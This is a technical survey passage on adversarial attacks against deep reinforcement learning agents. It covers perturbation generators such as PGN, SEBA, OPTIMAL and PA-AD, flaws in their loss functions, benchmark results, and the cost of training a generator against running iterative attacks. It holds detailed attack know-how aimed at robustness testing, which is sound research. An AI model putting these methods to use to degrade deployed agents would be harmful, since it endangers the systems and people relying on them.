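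For each batch of observations, the generator then outputs one perturbation per observation, and the attacker fits these to the budget. If the attacker clips every pixel to the range from −ε to ε during training, any pixel whose raw output falls outside that range has zero gradient, so the generator gets no signal to bring it back. Passing the raw output *u* through ε · tanh(u) respects the same limit and leaves a small gradient. Rescaling the whole perturbation also works, but under an ℓ∞ limit a single pixel at ten times the budget shrinks all the others to a tenth of their size. A hinge penalty alone doesn't guarantee that perturbations stay within the budget, so an attacker who trains with one still has to clip the perturbations when using them. After adding the perturbation, the attacker clips the altered observation to the valid pixel range.

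The attacker then passes the altered observation s̃ through the policy and computes the loss from the resulting Q-values or action probabilities. The policy's weights stay frozen, but the gradient still has to pass through the policy to reach the generator. Most software has separate settings for freezing weights and switching off gradients, and an implementation that switches off gradients for the whole policy will leave the generator untrained.

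In the backward pass, the chain rule gives

∇_θ J = (∂G_θ(s)/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ J(s̃).

The factor ∇ J(s̃) is the gradient that PGD would use to move the pixels from that point. Generator training instead backpropagates it through the budget step and into the generator to update the generator's weights. Each training example therefore requires one forward and one backward pass through the policy, the same as a PGD step, plus one of each through the generator. Losses that compare the altered Q-values with the original ones also need a forward pass on the clean observation, but the attacker can do this once and store the result.

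Training continues until the loss stops improving on observations from games outside the training data. The attacker then measures the return over full games with the generator in place. The generator may need retraining if the victim's weights change, and Tretschk and colleagues assume the victim is fixed.

### The perturbation generation network

In *PGN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to DQN agents in Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Q\*bert. They built the perturbation generation network (PGN) to test agents quickly, and a single pass through it was faster than any gradient attack they timed.

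The training loss has three terms:

L(θ) = α ‖s − s̃‖₂ + L_y + β max(‖δ‖₂ − C, 0).

The α term mildly penalizes any change to the observation, as in Baluja and Fischer's loss. The β term is AdvGAN's hinge. L_y measures how well the perturbation misleads the agent and differs between the targeted and untargeted versions. Although Li and colleagues describe PGN as inspired by GANs, the loss has no discriminator.

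Each version of the attack comes in two network designs. One is an autoencoder, which compresses its input to a smaller representation and expands it again. The other resembles the generator of a GAN. The four variants are T-PGNA and T-PGNG for the targeted attack, and U-PGNA and U-PGNG for the untargeted one.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training data | 20 episodes |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 40 |
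| Batch size | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |
| α, weight of the distance | 0.01 |
| β, weight of the hinge | 1 |
| C, threshold for the ℓ2 norm | 0.1 |
| κ, multiplier in the re-ranking step | 10 |

On the usual Atari input, an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 is an average change of less than a sixth of a grey level per pixel. The image quality that Li and colleagues report is too low for a change that small. They measure quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for pixels between 0 and 1 equals −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared change. A norm of 0.1 would give about 64 decibels, but they report 15.9 for T-PGNA in Pong, which corresponds to a norm of about 27. For FGSM, the stated budget of 0.1 per pixel would keep the ratio at or above 20 decibels, but they report 6.1. Either the pixels were on another scale or the attacks exceeded their limits, so anyone who repeats the experiment should fix a budget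 and enforce it by clipping.

The untargeted loss is

L_y = 10 − log (Q(s, a\*) − Q(s̃, a\*))²,

where a\* is the action the agent prefers on the clean observation. Minimising it makes the Q-value of a\* change as much as possible, but the square removes the sign. If Q(s, a\*) is 2.0, lowering it to 0 and raising it to 4.0 give exactly the same loss, though raising it makes the agent more likely to keep its action. The loss also goes to infinity where the change is zero. A generator that starts by raising the value therefore has to cross that barrier before it can lower it. And even a large drop achieves nothing if the other actions' values fall just as far.

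These flaws probably explain why U-PGNA left more than 96% of actions unchanged in three of the four games. It would be better to minimize the score of a\* minus the highest score among the other actions, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, because this difference falls only when the agent comes closer to switching actions.

### The re-ranking step, and where it fails

The targeted version of PGN uses the action with the lowest Q-value on the clean observation as its target. Li and colleagues adapt Baluja and Fischer's re-ranking: they replace the target's Q-value with κ times the highest Q-value, leave the other Q-values unchanged, and normalise the result to a probability distribution. L_y is the mean squared difference between this distribution and the Q-values on the altered observation.

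Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The third is the worst, so its value becomes 10 × 2.0 = 20. Dividing each value by the new sum, 23.5, gives about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.85. The worst action now has by far the largest value, and the other two keep their order.

Li and colleagues do not specify how they normalise, which matters because a softmax turns 2.0, 1.5 and 20 into almost exactly 0, 0 and 1, hiding the order of the other actions. Their formula also compares the normalised list with raw Q-values. Taken literally, this means the generator must bring the agent's Q-values down to 0.09, 0.06 and 0.85, although swapping their order would be enough. An implementation should put both sets of values on the same scale.

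A more serious problem arises when every Q-value is negative. If the values are −0.5, −1.5 and −2.0 and the target is the third action, multiplying the highest value by 10 lowers the target's value from −2.0 to −5, when it should have risen above −0.5. A softmax turns the new list into about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.01, so the generator would learn to make the agent prefer the action it already prefers. Dividing by the sum, −7, instead gives 0.07, 0.21 and 0.71. The target comes first only because dividing by a negative number reverses the order, which also puts the agent's best action last.

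Q-values with mixed signs can also produce outputs that are not probabilities. For example, 0.1, −1.0 and −1.2 become 0.1, −1.0 and 1.0, which add up to 0.1. Dividing by that sum gives 1, −10 and 10.

Baluja and Fischer's original rule doesn't have this problem, because a classifier's probabilities are never negative. Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Q\*bert never take points away, so a DQN's Q-values should mostly be positive in those games. In Pong, the agent loses a point for every ball it misses, and its Q-values can all be negative when it expects to miss the next one. The targeted attack still reduced the Pong scores to about the minimum, presumably because a strong agent rarely expects to lose a point in the games that supplied the training data. The attack could fail badly with a weaker agent, or in a task where every step has a negative reward.

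The attacker can easily fix this by converting the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax before applying the original rule with its factor of 1.5. The values −0.5, −1.5 and −2.0 then lead to targets of about 0.35, 0.13 and 0.52, in the intended order. Another easy fix is to set the target action's value to the highest Q-value plus a fixed margin, which works whether the Q-values are positive or negative.

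### Noise or observation as the input

Li and colleagues claim that PGN adapts its perturbations to the observation at each moment. But they write that the network generates the perturbation from "a noise z", and they describe the autoencoder as reconstructing input noise. If noise is the only input, the network cannot adapt in this way, because its weights are fixed after training and it has no information about the current frame.

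For example, suppose the perturbation δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and the preferred action's lead is 0.5 − δ in one observation and 0.5 + δ in another. A generator that receives the observation can change both actions by outputting +1 for the first and −1 for the second. A generator that receives only noise cannot match its output to the observation. Any single value changes at most one of the two actions, and choosing at random between +1 and −1 changes half of them on average.

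This holds generally. If the noise *z* is independent of the observation, then

E over z and s of J(s + G(z)) ≤ max over δ of E over s of J(s + δ).

On average, a noise-fed generator cannot beat the best universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that an attacker can store and add without running a network. The generator can produce different patterns from new noise, but it cannot match them to the frames. This restriction should hurt the targeted version of PGN most, because its target, the worst action for the current observation, changes during the game.

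Poursaeed and colleagues compared the two kinds of generator input on photographs, using the same loss and budget for both. Averaged over ten target classes, the classifier predicted the target for 52.0% of images when the generator received a fixed noise pattern, and for 89.1% when the generator received the image. Tretschk and colleagues feed the observation to the generator, as AdvGAN does with images. So does *SEBA* (2025), a more recent attack on reinforcement learning agents that works without the policy's gradients. The term "universal" can obscure the distinction. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) separates the two kinds of generator but calls both universal, on the grounds that a trained generator works for any image.

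A tester can check whether a generator adapts to the observation by applying the perturbation it made for one frame to a frame from much later in the game. If the agent's return falls just as far with perturbations swapped in this way, the generator is not usefully adapting. The check is worthwhile even for a generator that receives the observation, since Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks received each input and still produced nearly the same pattern for all of them.

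### Storing only part of the search

All the generators above use the policy only during training. Amos calls such models fully amortised and contrasts them with semi-amortised ones, which still evaluate the objective for each new input but start from something learned in advance.

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a semi-amortised attack on DreamerV3, an agent that acts on a running memory of past frames. Before the attack, they run PGD on frames from normal play and collect the resulting perturbations. They then use singular value decomposition to extract the 32 directions that account for most of what these perturbations have in common. During the attack, they search only over combinations of those directions, so they optimise 32 numbers per frame instead of 12,288. They start each search from the previous frame's solution and average the new solution with it, so the perturbation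 changes smoothly.

Each step of this search still needs a forward and a backward pass through the agent, because the attack computes the full pixel gradient before projecting it onto the 32 stored directions. These directions therefore don't make each step much faster, and can save time only by reducing the number of steps.

In a simulated walking task, with a budget of 24 grey levels, the attack reduced the agent's reward by 26%, compared with 23% for a universal perturbation. This gain is modest for an attack that needs gradients at every frame. The loss function may partly explain it. Wang and colleagues also feed the altered observation to the critic, so the attack can lower the critic's estimates without changing the agent's actions.

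## Training a generator from queries alone

A tester may not have the policy's gradients, for instance when a supplier delivers the policy as a program that takes a frame and returns an action. The tester can then observe only the actions and the rewards that follow. The tester can't differentiate these with respect to the pixels, so the training loop in the previous section doesn't work. But the tester can use the rewards to measure how much an action reduces the agent's total reward over the rest of the episode, which most gradient attacks ignore.

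Some attackers use the rewards to train the attack by trial and error, as a reinforcement learning agent. SEBA instead fits a network that predicts the return under attack, and uses that network's gradient to train a generator.

### The attacker as an agent

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) developed the trial-and-error method that later papers call OPTIMAL, which does not need the victim's gradients. With the victim's policy frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. It observes the true state *s*, its action is a perturbation Δ, and it receives −r whenever the victim receives r. The algorithm fits s + Δ to the budget, lets the victim act on the result, and stores the state, the perturbation, the negated reward and the next state. PPO then updates the attack network using these records.

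The best policy for this decision process is the worst-case adversary in the formal model, so the method trains toward the right objective. PPO only approximates that policy, which is why Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks.

The tests of OPTIMAL used simulated robots whose observations contain between 11 and 111 numbers. In Ant, a four-legged running task, the agent normally scores 5,687. The strongest earlier attack, which follows the gradient of a specially trained critic, reduced the score to 268. OPTIMAL reduced it to −872 by making the robot run the wrong way. These figures are for the best of many attackers trained with different settings, and the settings matter a great deal. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, tried 216 settings of OPTIMAL on a two-legged walking task with a normal score of 4,472. Only one setting brought the score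 below 2,000 and most left it above 4,000, so one failed attempt to train an attacker is weak evidence that a policy is robust.

OPTIMAL hardly worked on Atari frames. After 5 million frames of training, it reduced a DQN agent's Pong score only from 21 to 20, while FGSM reduced it to −10 at the same budget.

### Why trial and error fails on pixels

A reinforcement learning attacker varies its perturbations at random and makes those that preceded low rewards more likely. SEBA's image observations contain 3 × 84 × 84 = 21,168 values. A random pattern over that many values has about 1/√21,168, or 1/145, of the effect of a pattern aligned with the gradient. Nearly every trial therefore leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, and the small differences in reward can't be distinguished from the ordinary variation between episodes.

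Averaging over trials helps only slowly. Suppose the return responded linearly to the perturbation, with gradient *g*, and had no other source of variation. A trial with random perturbation *u* reveals just one number, g · u. If the attacker averages (g · u)u over *k* trials in *n* dimensions, the cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is about

√(k / (k + n + 1)).

Reaching a cosine of 0.7 takes roughly *n* trials, or about 21,000 for one frame. It would take about 18 trials if there were only 18 numbers to choose. An attack network can apply what it learns from one frame to similar frames, but real returns are far noisier than this example assumes.

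Attacks can also fall short when observations have few dimensions. Sun and colleagues attacked an agent in MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The observation has only two numbers, yet OPTIMAL lowered the agent's score only to −128 (the lowest possible is −200). Sun and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, which give a randomly exploring attacker little indication of which perturbations help.

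### Choosing the action before the pixels

Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, divides the attack between a learned "director" and an "actor" that is not learned. If the victim always takes its preferred action, the director picks the action the victim should take instead. If the victim samples from a probability distribution, the director picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities, using one number per action. The actor then looks for the allowed perturbation that moves the policy furthest toward the director's choice. In most of the Atari tests, the actor used a single FGSM step.

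The director learns by reinforcement learning with reward −r, so it can plan ahead and allow a good move that leads to more harm later. In an Atari game it chooses at most 18 numbers, while OPTIMAL has to choose 28,224.

This reduction doesn't necessarily exclude the best attack. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always shifts the action probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director can ignore smaller shifts. The proof assumes that the actor finds the furthest allowed shift exactly, which one FGSM step doesn't guarantee. The actor also helps PA-AD early in training, because even an untrained director causes large changes in the policy, while an untrained OPTIMAL attacker only adds random noise.

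In the same Pong test, PA-AD took the DQN agent's score to −21 with a budget of 0.0002, or a twentieth of a grey level. In the Atari game RoadRunner, with a budget of 3/255, it left an agent trained to resist attacks with 1,366 points, compared with 9,808 under the strongest of four gradient attacks. It left the MountainCar agent with a score of −199. In HalfCheetah, however, OPTIMAL did more damage than PA-AD (−660 against −356). A tester restricted to queries can't use PA-AD, because its actor needs the victim's gradients at every frame.

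In *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Sun reduce the search without using those gradients. Their method, advRL-GAN, uses an encoder to compress each frame into a set of features, adds a learned vector to them, and uses a decoder to produce the altered frame. Training combines REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a discriminator and several auxiliary losses.

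This attack lowered an A3C agent's average score in Pong from 20.6 to −12.1, although it changed each pixel by only about 0.04 of a grey level on average. Perturbations transferred from a substitute policy left the agent's score at 19.5 or higher. In Chopper Command, the attack was only slightly more effective than the best transferred attack, leaving the agent with 1,767 points compared with 1,890. Each average covers only ten trials.

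The rewards alone may not have been enough. One auxiliary loss pushes the victim toward its least preferred action, and when Yu and Sun removed it, the Pong score returned to about 20.5. The attack also collapsed without either of the losses that keep the features and the image close to normal, so the problem may instead be that training is fragile in this game. An attacker who sees only the chosen action can't use the least-preferred-action loss, because it requires the victim's ranking of the actions.

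### SEBA's two stages

*SEBA* keeps the long-run objective but replaces random exploration of the pixels with a gradient. Its main addition is a substitute critic, the shadow critic, which estimates the return from taking action *a* after the altered observation s̃. The attack clips the generator's output to the budget.

Training repeats two stages for 20 rounds, with 5,000 steps in each stage. In the first stage, the generator stays fixed while the victim plays on altered observations. The attacker records the actions and rewards and trains the critic towards

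y = r + γ E[ Q(s̃ₙₑₓₜ, a) ], with *a* drawn from π(· | s̃ₙₑₓₜ).

Both the next observation and the next action in this target come from play under attack. The shadow critic therefore learns the return the agent will get if the attack continues, whereas an ordinary critic estimates the return if the attack stops after the current step. Suppose an action earns nothing now but leads to a state worth 10 to an undisturbed agent and 1 to an agent under attack. With γ = 0.99, the ordinary critic values the action at 9.9 and the shadow critic values it at 0.99.

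In the second stage, the critic stays fixed while the generator and a discriminator train against each other. The generator minimises the average of

−log D(s̃) + λ Q(s̃, a),

with D defined as in AdvGAN. The left-hand term rewards realistic images, and the right-hand term rewards a low predicted return. The experiments use λ = 1, but Q grows with the size of the rewards, so a tester may need a different value for another task. A later formula in the paper has the opposite sign for the Q term, and anyone who implements that version will train the generator to raise the predicted return.

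The critic's estimates hold only for the current generator, so the stages alternate to give the critic new data as the generator changes.

Most of that data comes from a world model, a network that converts frames into discrete codes and predicts the next codes and the reward. After 200,000 training updates, it generates four imagined steps for every real one, which reduces environment steps from 800,000 to 160,000. The victim policy still has to choose an action for each imagined frame, so it is still queried 800,000 times. SEBA therefore requires a tester who can submit imagined frames to the policy, rather than only watch it play.

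### Where the gradient comes from

A white-box attacker can differentiate a critic's estimate through the policy. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in HalfCheetah, backpropagating from the critic to the action, and from the action through the policy to the observation. A black-box attacker can't take the last of these steps. SEBA treats the victim's action as a fixed number and uses the critic's image input instead:

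∇_θ L = (∂G_θ(s)/∂θ)ᵀ [ λ ∇Q(s̃, a) − ∇ log D(s̃) ],

where the gradients in brackets are with respect to s̃. One backward pass through the critic gives a direction for all 21,168 numbers at once, without any trial and error over pixels.

This direction may not harm the agent. Given the true state and the action, the environment responds in the same way whichever image the agent received. A perfect critic that recognised the true state under any perturbation would give every allowed image the same value, so its gradient would be zero. Following the gradient can also lower the critic's estimate without changing the victim's action, which is a risk with any attack that feeds altered observations to a critic.

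The attack probably works because the critic and the policy have similar weaknesses. Both are networks trained on the same kind of image, so a pattern that makes the critic predict a low return may also mislead the policy. The critic can also learn which perturbations came before low returns.

An ablation in *SEBA* suggests that shared weaknesses account for most of the effect and that training on altered observations adds to it. When the critic was trained on clean observations, it could not learn the effects of perturbations, and the attack became weaker. The victim's return rose from 35.7 to 118.1 in Walker Walk and from 1.6 to 19.3 in Cheetah Run, still far below the normal returns of 944 and 859.

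### Results on five robot tasks

The main experiments use five MuJoCo tasks in which the agent controls a simulated robot from images. The victims were trained with DrQ-SAC, an algorithm for learning continuous control from images. Every attack had a budget of 8/255, and each result is the mean return over ten random seeds.

| Task | No attack | PGD | KL attack | SimBA | OPTIMAL | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
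| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 29 | 52 | 272 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 150 | 69 | 631 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 39 | 33 | 326 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 26 | 2.7 | 593 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 332 | 1.3 |
| Victim queries per attacked frame | – | 20 | 11 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

SEBA produced the lowest return in every task, but its advantage over PGD is misleading. SimBA, which tries small changes to each frame and keeps those that help, beat PGD in four of the five tasks without access to gradients, which suggests that the PGD attack used a poor loss or was poorly tuned. The KL attack, which uses gradients to change the policy's actions as much as possible, is a better white-box baseline. It reduced the Cheetah Run return to 29 with about half as many queries per frame as PGD.

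SEBA still did more damage than the KL attack in four tasks. In Hopper Stand, the difference is not meaningful. SEBA's mean there is 1.25 with a standard deviation of 3.75, as nine scores of zero and one of 12.5 would give. The figures for PGD and the KL attack fit the same pattern, so the ranking depends on a single nonzero run for each attack.

OPTIMAL performed poorly despite having 4 million environment steps and as many victim queries for training, which fits the argument about exploring pixels. With the same training budget, PA-AD left the victim with 147 points in Cheetah Run, but the version tested differs from Sun and colleagues' design. *SEBA* rebuilt both attacks with its own generator architecture and describes both as policies that output the perturbation directly. It also lists no victim queries per frame for PA-AD, while the original actor takes a gradient step through the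 victim at every frame. The result therefore doesn't show how well PA-AD's division of the problem works on these tasks.

SEBA can also push one part of the victim's action into a chosen range. When the range covered a tenth of the possible values, SEBA succeeded on 91% to 99% of steps, compared with 37% to 77% for PGD. The paper writes the range as a constraint on the victim's action, but a black-box attacker can't compute the gradient of that action. To repeat this, a tester could train the critic on a separate reward for landing in the range, much as Tretschk and colleagues gave their Pong attacker its own reward.

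All of these victims lack a running memory of past frames, which may make them easier to attack. The KL attack cut the DrQ-SAC agent's return on Walker Walk by 84%. When Wang and colleagues used the same attack with three times the budget on DreamerV3, which has such a memory, the return on that task fell by only 1.8%.

### Atari, where PA-AD is stronger

*SEBA* also reports results on three Atari games with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, as the victim.

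| Game | No attack | KL attack | OPTIMAL | SEBA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 21 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| Pong | 21 | 15 | 18 | 3 | −21 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 3,364 | 7,400 | 982 | 443 |

PA-AD did the most damage in all three games. SEBA trained with 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 victim queries, while PA-AD and OPTIMAL each used 2 million steps and 2 million queries.

SEBA's advantage over the KL attack may be overstated. The KL attack left a score of 15 in Pong with a budget of 8/255, but Sun and colleagues reduced a DQN agent to the same score with a budget about 157 times smaller. In Tekgul and Marchal's tests, plain FGSM reduced a DQN agent's score to −21 with a third of SEBA's budget. Rainbow may be harder to attack than DQN, but a difference this large suggests that the baseline was weak. SEBA's score of 3 is still useful to a tester who has only queries, but FGSM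 is a better first choice for a tester with gradients.

### Which parts a tester needs

The discriminator mainly affects how the images look. *SEBA* measures this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares clean and altered images using the features of an image-recognition network. Lower values mean closer matches. On the robot tasks, removing the discriminator raised the distance from 62 to 97 but had little effect on the returns. In Walker Walk, the attack became stronger, with a return of 23 instead of 36. Removing advRL-GAN's discriminator lowered the Pong score from about −12 to −21, but the average perturbation became 19 times as large because that method has no fixed budget. With a fixed budget, a tester can usually do without the discriminator.

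The world model saves environment steps but doesn't consistently make the attack stronger. Removing it lowered the return from 1.6 to 0.2 in Cheetah Run, raised it from 17 to 28 in Walker Run, and changed little in the other tasks. A world model is worth training if each environment step is slow or expensive, as on a physical robot. An Atari emulator is probably faster than the network that would replace it.

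Neither change reduces the number of victim queries, which may be the main constraint if a supplier charges for each one or limits the rate. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) addresses this constraint for image classifiers by training more on each answer, updating the network that proposes perturbations 120 times and its critic 40 times per query. The same idea could help SEBA, which already stores its queries and could train its critic on them more often. The classifier attack would be impractical against a policy because it searches separately for each image and allows up to 10,000 queries per search. At that limit, attacking 80 frames would use as many victim queries as SEBA's entire training on a robot task.

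## Time per input, and when training a generator pays

A trained generator makes one forward pass for each observation, while a gradient attack with K steps makes K forward and K backward passes through the policy. In *GENADA*, a study of generators that attack time-series classifiers, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) say that iterative attacks are slow because of this repeated backpropagation. Whether a generator saves time overall depends on how long it takes to train and how many observations the tester attacks.

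### The cost model

Let f and b be the times for a forward and a backward pass through the policy, g the time for one pass through the generator, and T_train the time to train it. Attacking N observations takes

N · K · (f + b) with the iterative attack, and

T_train + N · g with the generator.

The two totals are equal at the break-even number,

N\* = T_train / (K(f + b) − g).

The denominator is the time the generator saves on each input. If it is zero or negative, training never pays.

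A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so a gradient step takes about as long as three forward passes. A generator as large as the policy would then be about 3 times as fast as FGSM and 150 times as fast as 50-step PGD. These speedups shrink if the generator is larger than the policy, which is likely on Atari because a DQN has only a few layers and the generator has to output a value for every pixel. They also shrink if the generator runs more than once per input, as in an iterative version of GENADA that uses up to 20 passes.

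Some "generative" attacks need more than one pass per input. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) is slow because it runs a new search over an image generator's internal variables for each image, and attacks based on diffusion models were the slowest in its timings. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), only two variants of FGSM were faster than the basic diffusion method. These generative attacks all take N · K · (time per step), and their steps are slow. A universal perturbation, by contrast, needs tens to thousands of passes in advance and none afterwards, according to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024).

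A tester can estimate the training cost in passes before starting. Training on M observations for E epochs processes M × E examples, and each one needs a forward and a backward pass through both networks. If the networks are the same size, an example costs as much as two gradient steps, and the break-even number against a K-step attack is roughly

N\* ≈ 2ME / K.

Li and colleagues trained PGN on 20 episodes for 40 epochs. At 1,250 frames a game, that is 25,000 observations and a million training examples. PGN's total computation, including training, would match that of the 50-step PGD in their tests after about 40,000 observations, or 32 games. They averaged each score over ten games, so by this estimate, training PGN took about three times as much computation as running PGD on every frame of the Pong test.

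Baronov and colleagues also describe a way to train the generator with less computation, using a regression loss on stored perturbations from an iterative attack. Only that initial attack uses the victim, so the computation per epoch depends on the generator alone. With a 10-step attack and 40 epochs, each training observation needs 10 gradient steps through the victim instead of 40. This saves a lot of computation when the victim is a large network, but little when it is an Atari policy smaller than the generator. The regression loss may also lead the generator to average two effective perturbations into a useless one.

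### Published timings

Li and colleagues report times per input only as orders of magnitude. The autoencoder version of targeted PGN took about 0.0001, the GAN-style version about 0.001 and Carlini-Wagner about 0.1, with FGSM and PGD in between. They don't give the unit, the hardware or the training time. Seconds per observation is the natural reading, and it agrees with other measurements. Fifty Carlini-Wagner iterations in 0.1 s would take 2 ms each, which is close to the times Tekgul and Marchal measured for an FGSM step on an Nvidia Quadro P5000 in Pong, 1.3 ms against a DQN agent and 2.1 ms against PPO and A2C agents.

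PGN is 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Carlini-Wagner. Its autoencoder version is about 13 times as fast as a single gradient step, which takes 1.3 ms, but its GAN-style version is barely faster than that step.

Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020) claim that CAG, a generator for attacking image classifiers, is at least 500 times as fast as both PGD and Carlini-Wagner. On a Tesla V100, CAG altered 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in 1.44 s, while PGD with up to 50 steps took 12 minutes 56 seconds, or 539 times as long. Carlini-Wagner took over ten hours for only 1,000 images, so it was more than 250,000 times slower per image. Most of that ratio comes from the settings, which allowed Carlini-Wagner 10 values of the constant *c* with 10,000 iterations each, or 100,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 50 in the PGN tests.

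The ratio for PGD is also larger than the value of about 150 expected from the number of passes if the networks were the same size. CAG's network may need less computation than the classifier, but the software probably explains part of the difference. Phan and colleagues ran the iterative attacks in a toolbox whose original version, described in *Foolbox* (2017), takes one input at a time. Its attacks also adjust their settings as they run, and even its FGSM searches for the smallest step that works. CAG can process many images together, and its time of 0.14 ms per image suggests that it did. The toolbox's developers later rewrote all the attacks to handle batches.

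Phan and colleagues do not give CAG's training time, but they trained it for 500 epochs, or 25 million examples with this dataset's 50,000 training images. By the rough formula, CAG's total time, including training, would match that of 50-step PGD at a million images, a hundred times as many as they attacked. Xiao and colleagues also say that AdvGAN needs extra training time, but not how much. They report that it generates 1,000 inputs in less than 0.01 s, compared with 0.06 s for FGSM. At a saving of about 0.05 ms per input, AdvGAN would have to generate 12 million inputs to make up for even ten minutes of training.

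More recent work on image models also reports training time. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) trained a generator, Tricker, to make AI-generated images pass as real. They compared it with two iterative attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG, on an Nvidia RTX 5000 Ada. Tricker took 13.2 ms per image whichever detector it attacked.

| Detector attacked | Tricker's training time | MIG, per image | Break-even with MIG | MuMoDIG, per image | Break-even with MuMoDIG |
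|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s | 608 images | 5.55 s | 1,730 images |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s | 1,296 | 2.16 s | 4,693 |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s | 1,322 | 2.35 s | 4,998 |
| GramNet | 0.8 hours | 0.37 s | 7,956 | 0.49 s | 5,954 |

Tricker makes up for its training time after the fewest images against D³, because D³'s gradients are the slowest to compute. It needs the most images against GramNet, where training takes the least time but the gradients are quick to compute. Awad and colleagues trained a separate Tricker for each combination of detector and image source, and tested each combination on 2,000 images. In four of the eight comparisons in the table, the iterative attack would have processed all 2,000 images in less time than it took to train Tricker.

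Differentiating an Atari policy takes much less computation than differentiating any of these detectors. Tricker's single pass takes ten times as long as an FGSM step against the Pong agent. The hardware differs and Tricker's images are larger, at 256 by 256 pixels in colour, but the comparison shows that a forward pass through a large generator can take longer than a gradient step through a small policy.

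*Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) compares two generators that alter photographs to stop AI models from working out where they were taken. For about 500 images, an iterative attack took 43.5 minutes. One generator, ReasonBreak, took 5 minutes 20 seconds, after 6.5 hours of training on one GPU. The other, AnyAttack, took 2.5 minutes, after about a week of training on three Nvidia A100 GPUs. Including training, ReasonBreak matches the iterative attack's total time at about 5,100 images. AnyAttack matches it at about 123,000, or about 369,000 if each GPU's training time is counted separately. ReasonBreak is the better choice for a tester who has to do the training, for any realistic number of images, even though AnyAttack is about twice as fast per image.

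### Break-even for an Atari policy

Suppose a generator takes 600 s to train and 0.1 ms per input. The training time is assumed because nobody has published one for PGN, but it is plausible. A million training examples require about two million gradient steps. At 1.3 ms each, these would take 43 minutes one at a time, or 20 seconds in batches of 128 with perfect efficiency.

| Attack the generator replaces | Time per input | Saving per input | Break-even | Games of 1,250 frames |
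|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 50 iterations | 100 ms | 99.9 ms | about 6,000 inputs | 5 |
| FGSM against a PPO agent | 2.1 ms | 2.0 ms | 300,000 | 240 |
| FGSM against a DQN agent | 1.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 500,000 | 400 |

A generator that takes 1 ms per input, like the GAN-style PGN, would have to produce 2 million inputs before the time it saved over the 1.3 ms attack equaled its training time. On the two robot tasks that Tekgul and Marchal timed, FGSM took only about 0.3 ms, so a generator could save even less time there.

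A test over ten games at each of five budgets requires 62,500 perturbations. Carlini-Wagner takes 1 hour 44 minutes to produce them, the generator about 10 minutes including its training, and FGSM 81 seconds. Replacing Carlini-Wagner with a generator is therefore well worth it in this example. Replacing FGSM would make the test over seven times as long, so it would be worthwhile only if the generator does more damage.

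The number of steps varies by input when an iterative attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so the break-even estimate should use the average as K. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) found that PGD finished almost immediately on vulnerable inputs but ran until its 60-second limit on inputs where no attack succeeded. Suppose PGD changes the action at the first step on nine frames out of ten and uses all 50 steps on the tenth. The average is 5.9 steps, and PGN's estimated break-even rises from 40,000 observations to about 340,000. Against a robust policy the average is close to 50, so a generator saves the most time on the policies that are hardest to attack.

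### The simulator takes time too

A test also has to run the simulator and the policy at every step. If these together take a time S, replacing the attack speeds up the whole test by

(S + old attack time) / (S + new attack time).

Let S be 5 ms, an assumed figure for a fairly slow simulator. Cutting the attack from 100 ms to 0.1 ms makes it 1,000 times as fast, but the time per step falls only from 105 ms to 5.1 ms, a gain of about 21-fold. An attack that took no time would also give a 21-fold gain. FGSM, which takes 1.3 ms and needs no training, cuts the step to 6.3 ms, a gain of nearly 17-fold.

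The gain is even smaller if the tester attacks only at selected steps. With an attack on a quarter of the steps, the average step takes 30 ms with the slow attack and just over 5 ms with the generator, so the generator makes the test run six times as fast.

Atari emulators usually take much less than 5 ms a step. The Pong figures from Tekgul and Marchal imply that the DQN agent takes about 0.4 ms to choose and carry out an action. If that time includes the emulator's step, the generator makes the test about 200 times faster, and FGSM makes it about 60 times faster. Before training a generator, a tester should time some games without an attack to measure S and work out the largest possible speedup.

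### Break-even in queries

The same calculation can be done in queries instead of seconds, which makes the result independent of hardware. According to the figures in *SEBA*, its generator needs 800,000 victim queries to train on a robot task and none afterwards. SimBA needs 400 queries a frame, so the generator breaks even with it after 2,000 frames. Square, a black-box attack that works by random search, needs 202 queries a frame, so the generator breaks even with it after about 4,000 frames.

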